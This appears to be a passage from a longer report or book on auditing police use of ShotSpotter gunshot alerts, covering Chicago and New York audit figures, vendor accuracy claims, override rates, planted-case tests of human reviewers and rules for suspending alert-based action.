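For its 2021 report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, the Chicago Office of Inspector General traced every alert that Chicago police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. The city's emergency centre gives each incident an event number, and officers report a result under that number. The auditors looked up the result for each alert, then searched for the same number in the reports that officers write after stopping someone. They also searched the remaining stop reports for mentions of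 ShotSpotter and read a sample of 72.

Police had recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of the 50,176 alerts, or 9.1%. Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded result. Excluding those raises the share to 10.9%. If police had found evidence of a gun crime for all of them, the share would be about 26%.

The auditors could match only 1,056 alerts (2.1%) to a stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts and recovered at least one gun in 152 of the 1,056 cases. The records were poor, so these figures undercount the stops. In about 80% of the matches, officers had written only the last five of the event number's ten digits. In 13 of the 72 sampled reports, the officer named the right alert in the text but filed the stop under a different number.

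In ten of the 72 reports, officers who were not answering an alert cited the number of alerts in the area as a reason for a stop or a pat-down. One man had raised his middle finger at a passing patrol car. The officers saw something heavy in his pocket and wrote that, with so many alerts and so much gang activity nearby, they thought it might be a gun. They found no weapon. Ten reports can't show how common this was, but in these cases alerts that police may never have confirmed helped to make people in the neighbourhood look suspicious.

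### What counts as a false alert

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that someone may have fired even when officers find nothing, because a gunman may pick up his shell casings and witnesses may have left or refuse to talk. This is a good objection, since the 9.1% is the share of alerts that police could confirm, and the system's precision could be much higher. The company also calls the alert itself "digital evidence" of gunfire. Someone else can check the alert by listening to the recording, but the alert can't corroborate itself.

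The company's own figures have the opposite fault. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company commissioned, puts accuracy at 97.69% and false alerts at 0.36% for 2019 to 2021. An error counted only if a police force reported it and the company agreed. To check whether forces that seldom report errors had inflated the result, Edgeworth left them out, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But even diligent forces miss false alerts, because officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether anyone fired.

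New York's police classify alerts using a better set of outcomes. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not settle 771 (82%), according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. Precision that month was therefore between 13% and 95%, depending on how many of the unsettled alerts were shootings. The 5% judged unfounded is more than ten times Edgeworth's rate of false alerts, although it covers one month in one city. The police told the auditors that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but they did not track whether it did.

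New York's contract ignored false alerts altogether. It measured performance as

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

and set a target of 90%. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, which gives 105/135, or 78%. If it had also sent 200 alerts about fireworks, the result would have been 305/335, or 91%, and it would have met the target.

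### Later studies of the same system

A gunshot system can be worth having even if police confirm few of its alerts, provided it helps them reach victims or solve shootings. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) compared areas with and without sensors in Chicago and Kansas City. Officers answering alerts generally stopped closer to the gunfire and arrived sooner than those answering calls, though not for every kind of shooting. In Chicago, police were 45% more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting. But police did not solve more shootings in either city, and gun violence did not fall.

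Responding to alerts leaves officers less time for other calls. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, estimated the effect in Chicago, where police districts got the gunshot sensors at different times. For emergency calls unrelated to gunfire, the sensors increased the time from call to dispatch by 22% and from call to arrival by 13%, and made an arrest 9% less likely.

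Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) reported that police then reached the most serious calls about four minutes faster in areas that had had sensors, according to Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. This fits Topper and Ferrazares's result but is weaker evidence. Vargas compared the six months before the shutdown, in spring and summer, with the six months after it, in autumn and winter, and response times fell across the whole city. He told a council committee that his study was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

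Vargas also had to leave out calls about gunshots, the calls that matter most here, because police data did not always separate ShotSpotter alerts from calls by the public. An extra field showing the source of each report would have solved this.

### What an override rate can't show

To prove their approvals are real, forces may point to the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. But the VioGén figures showed that a high acceptance rate is consistent with either careful or careless review. The same override rate can also mean different things for different software.

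| | Software right 97% of the time | Software right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | 30 | 400 |
| Overrides at a rate of 3% | 30 | 30 |
| Most errors those overrides could catch | All 30 | 30 of 400, or 7.5% |

If *o* is the override rate and *p* is the software's precision, reviewers catch at most *o* / (1 − *p*) of its errors. A 3% override rate could therefore be perfect for the accurate software but is far too low for the less accurate software.

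A high override rate is also ambiguous. SoundThinking's reviewers dismiss most of the sounds that reach them, but the rate doesn't show whether they dismiss the right ones. In Manhattan in 2022, they or the software wrongly dismissed 57 shootings that police learned about in other ways. Setting supervisors a target for overrides would make matters worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to refuse a few alerts without reading them.

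### Planting cases in a training copy

A better test gives reviewers cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. The auditor takes 50 true cases from closed files and prepares 50 false ones, each with a flaw that a reader could find. One might contain a previous tenant's conviction, and another might list a number plate that differs by one digit from the plate in the photograph. Reviewers see the cases in random order, with the names changed, on their usual screen and with their usual workload.

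Planted alerts must be confined to a training copy of the system that has no connection to dispatch. In the live system, a planted alert could send armed officers to someone's home, and cancelling it might not stop them, as happened with an alert at Kenwood.

Suppose two reviewers take the test. The last column shows how each reviewer's approval would change the 9% figure for the face match in the railway station example.

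| | True cases approved | False cases approved | Likelihood ratio | Probability after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 1.02 | 9% |
| Reviewer B | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 4.5 | 31% |

Reviewer A approves true and false cases almost equally often, so she is not checking in any useful sense. Reviewer B wrongly rejects five true cases but stops 40 false ones, and her approval raises the match above the 20% threshold for a street stop. In the million-person example, though, her review would raise precision only from 1.6% to about 7%.

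A test with few false cases can mislead an auditor. If a reviewer's true catch rate is *c*, the chance that she misses all 20 false cases in a test is (1 − *c*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *c* is about 14%. At 95% confidence, an auditor who sees her miss all 20 can conclude only that she catches no more than about 14% of errors. With 50 false cases and no catches, the limit falls to about 6%. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who catches all 20 may still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%. Reviewer B's 10 wrong approvals out of 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 34%, which is too wide a range to rank her against a colleague who wrongly approved 12.

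A specialist with plenty of time should try the false cases first, using the same screen as the reviewers. If she can't find the flaws either, the problem is the screen, and retraining the reviewers won't help.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder, and they may be more suspicious because half the test cases are false. If the authorisation record shows that Reviewer B takes two minutes over each test case and six seconds over each real one, her test result doesn't describe her ordinary work. The software fault in Allegheny County accidentally tested staff on live cases without their knowing that anything was wrong, but no police force should create such a fault on purpose.

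### Who can audit, and what they can see

| Auditor | Can usually see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The police force | Its own logs, including secret tips | Has an interest in good results and may not know the vendor's formula |
| An inspector general or city auditor | Police records across thousands of cases | Can't trace stops that nobody wrote up, and may only be able to recommend changes |
| A court | Documents and sworn testimony in the case before it | Sees few other cases, and a settlement can end the inquiry |
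| The public | Published data and the results of records requests | Can't see secret tips or what was on the supervisor's screen |

Chicago's Inspector General can demand documents by subpoena but can't change or end a city programme, according to a news report reposted by 1619 Education. New York's auditors advised the police not to renew the ShotSpotter contract without a fuller evaluation. The police disagreed, saying that losing the system might endanger the public.

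Lawsuits can uncover evidence that no city auditor requested, but many end before a judge rules on it. WTTW News reported that Chicago agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a claim that police used ShotSpotter alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby. The city will pay another $500,000 to a man charged with murder based on an alert.

Outside researchers depend on what others recorded. Divya Ramjee, who co-wrote a study of ShotSpotter in Detroit, told Michigan Public that better data on things like victims' outcomes could have made the study more conclusive. When outsiders use police data, the vendor can dispute its quality. The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law group, used Chicago's dispatch records to show that most alerts led to no criminal case report. Edgeworth Analytics called those records an inappropriate source in its *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice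 Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, another review that the vendor paid for. Chicago could not settle the question with the vendor's data either, because the city doesn't own it, as CBS News reported in *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement could take 8*.

A force should therefore insist on a contract that gives it a full copy of the alert data and lets it share the copy with auditors. It can run the planted-case test itself, but someone outside the unit should write the cases and keep the answers.

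### When to stop acting on alerts

A force should decide before an audit which results will make it stop, because it will be tempted to explain a bad result away afterwards. These are reasonable triggers, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgement:

- **Planted cases.** If a reviewer approves false cases about as often as true ones, her approvals no longer authorise any tactical action. If most reviewers do, the force suspends tactical action on that kind of alert.
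- **Precision.** If precision is below the bar for a response even when every unresolved alert counts as correct, that response stops. If it clears the bar only on that generous count, officers need corroboration first.
- **Missing outcomes.** If more than 10% of alerts have no recorded result, the force can't claim to know its precision. Chicago's 16.6% would have failed.
- **A serious error.** If officers point guns at someone whom the evidence on file would have cleared, the force stops acting on such alerts until it knows why.

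New York's contract had a weak numerical trigger. If the company missed its 90% target in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, the city got a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. Police still answered the alerts, and no number of false alerts could trigger the penalty. British Transport Police commanders can suspend a deployment, but that power doesn't specify when they should.

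Chicago has a chance to write a better rule. In November 2026, after more than 72% of voters backed a return to gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum, the city widened a planned trial to include every company on its shortlist, including SoundThinking, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. The city has asked bidders for 95% accuracy, but if it uses New York's formula, a company could reach that by sending more alerts.

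Suspension could also leave some gunshot victims unfound. SoundThinking says that, in the period the Inspector General studied, its alerts led Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than the public reported. That is the company's own count, but even a fraction of it would be a strong reason to keep sending someone to look. A force that fails its audit could still send a car to look for wounded people, while forbidding officers to stop or search anyone because of an alert alone.
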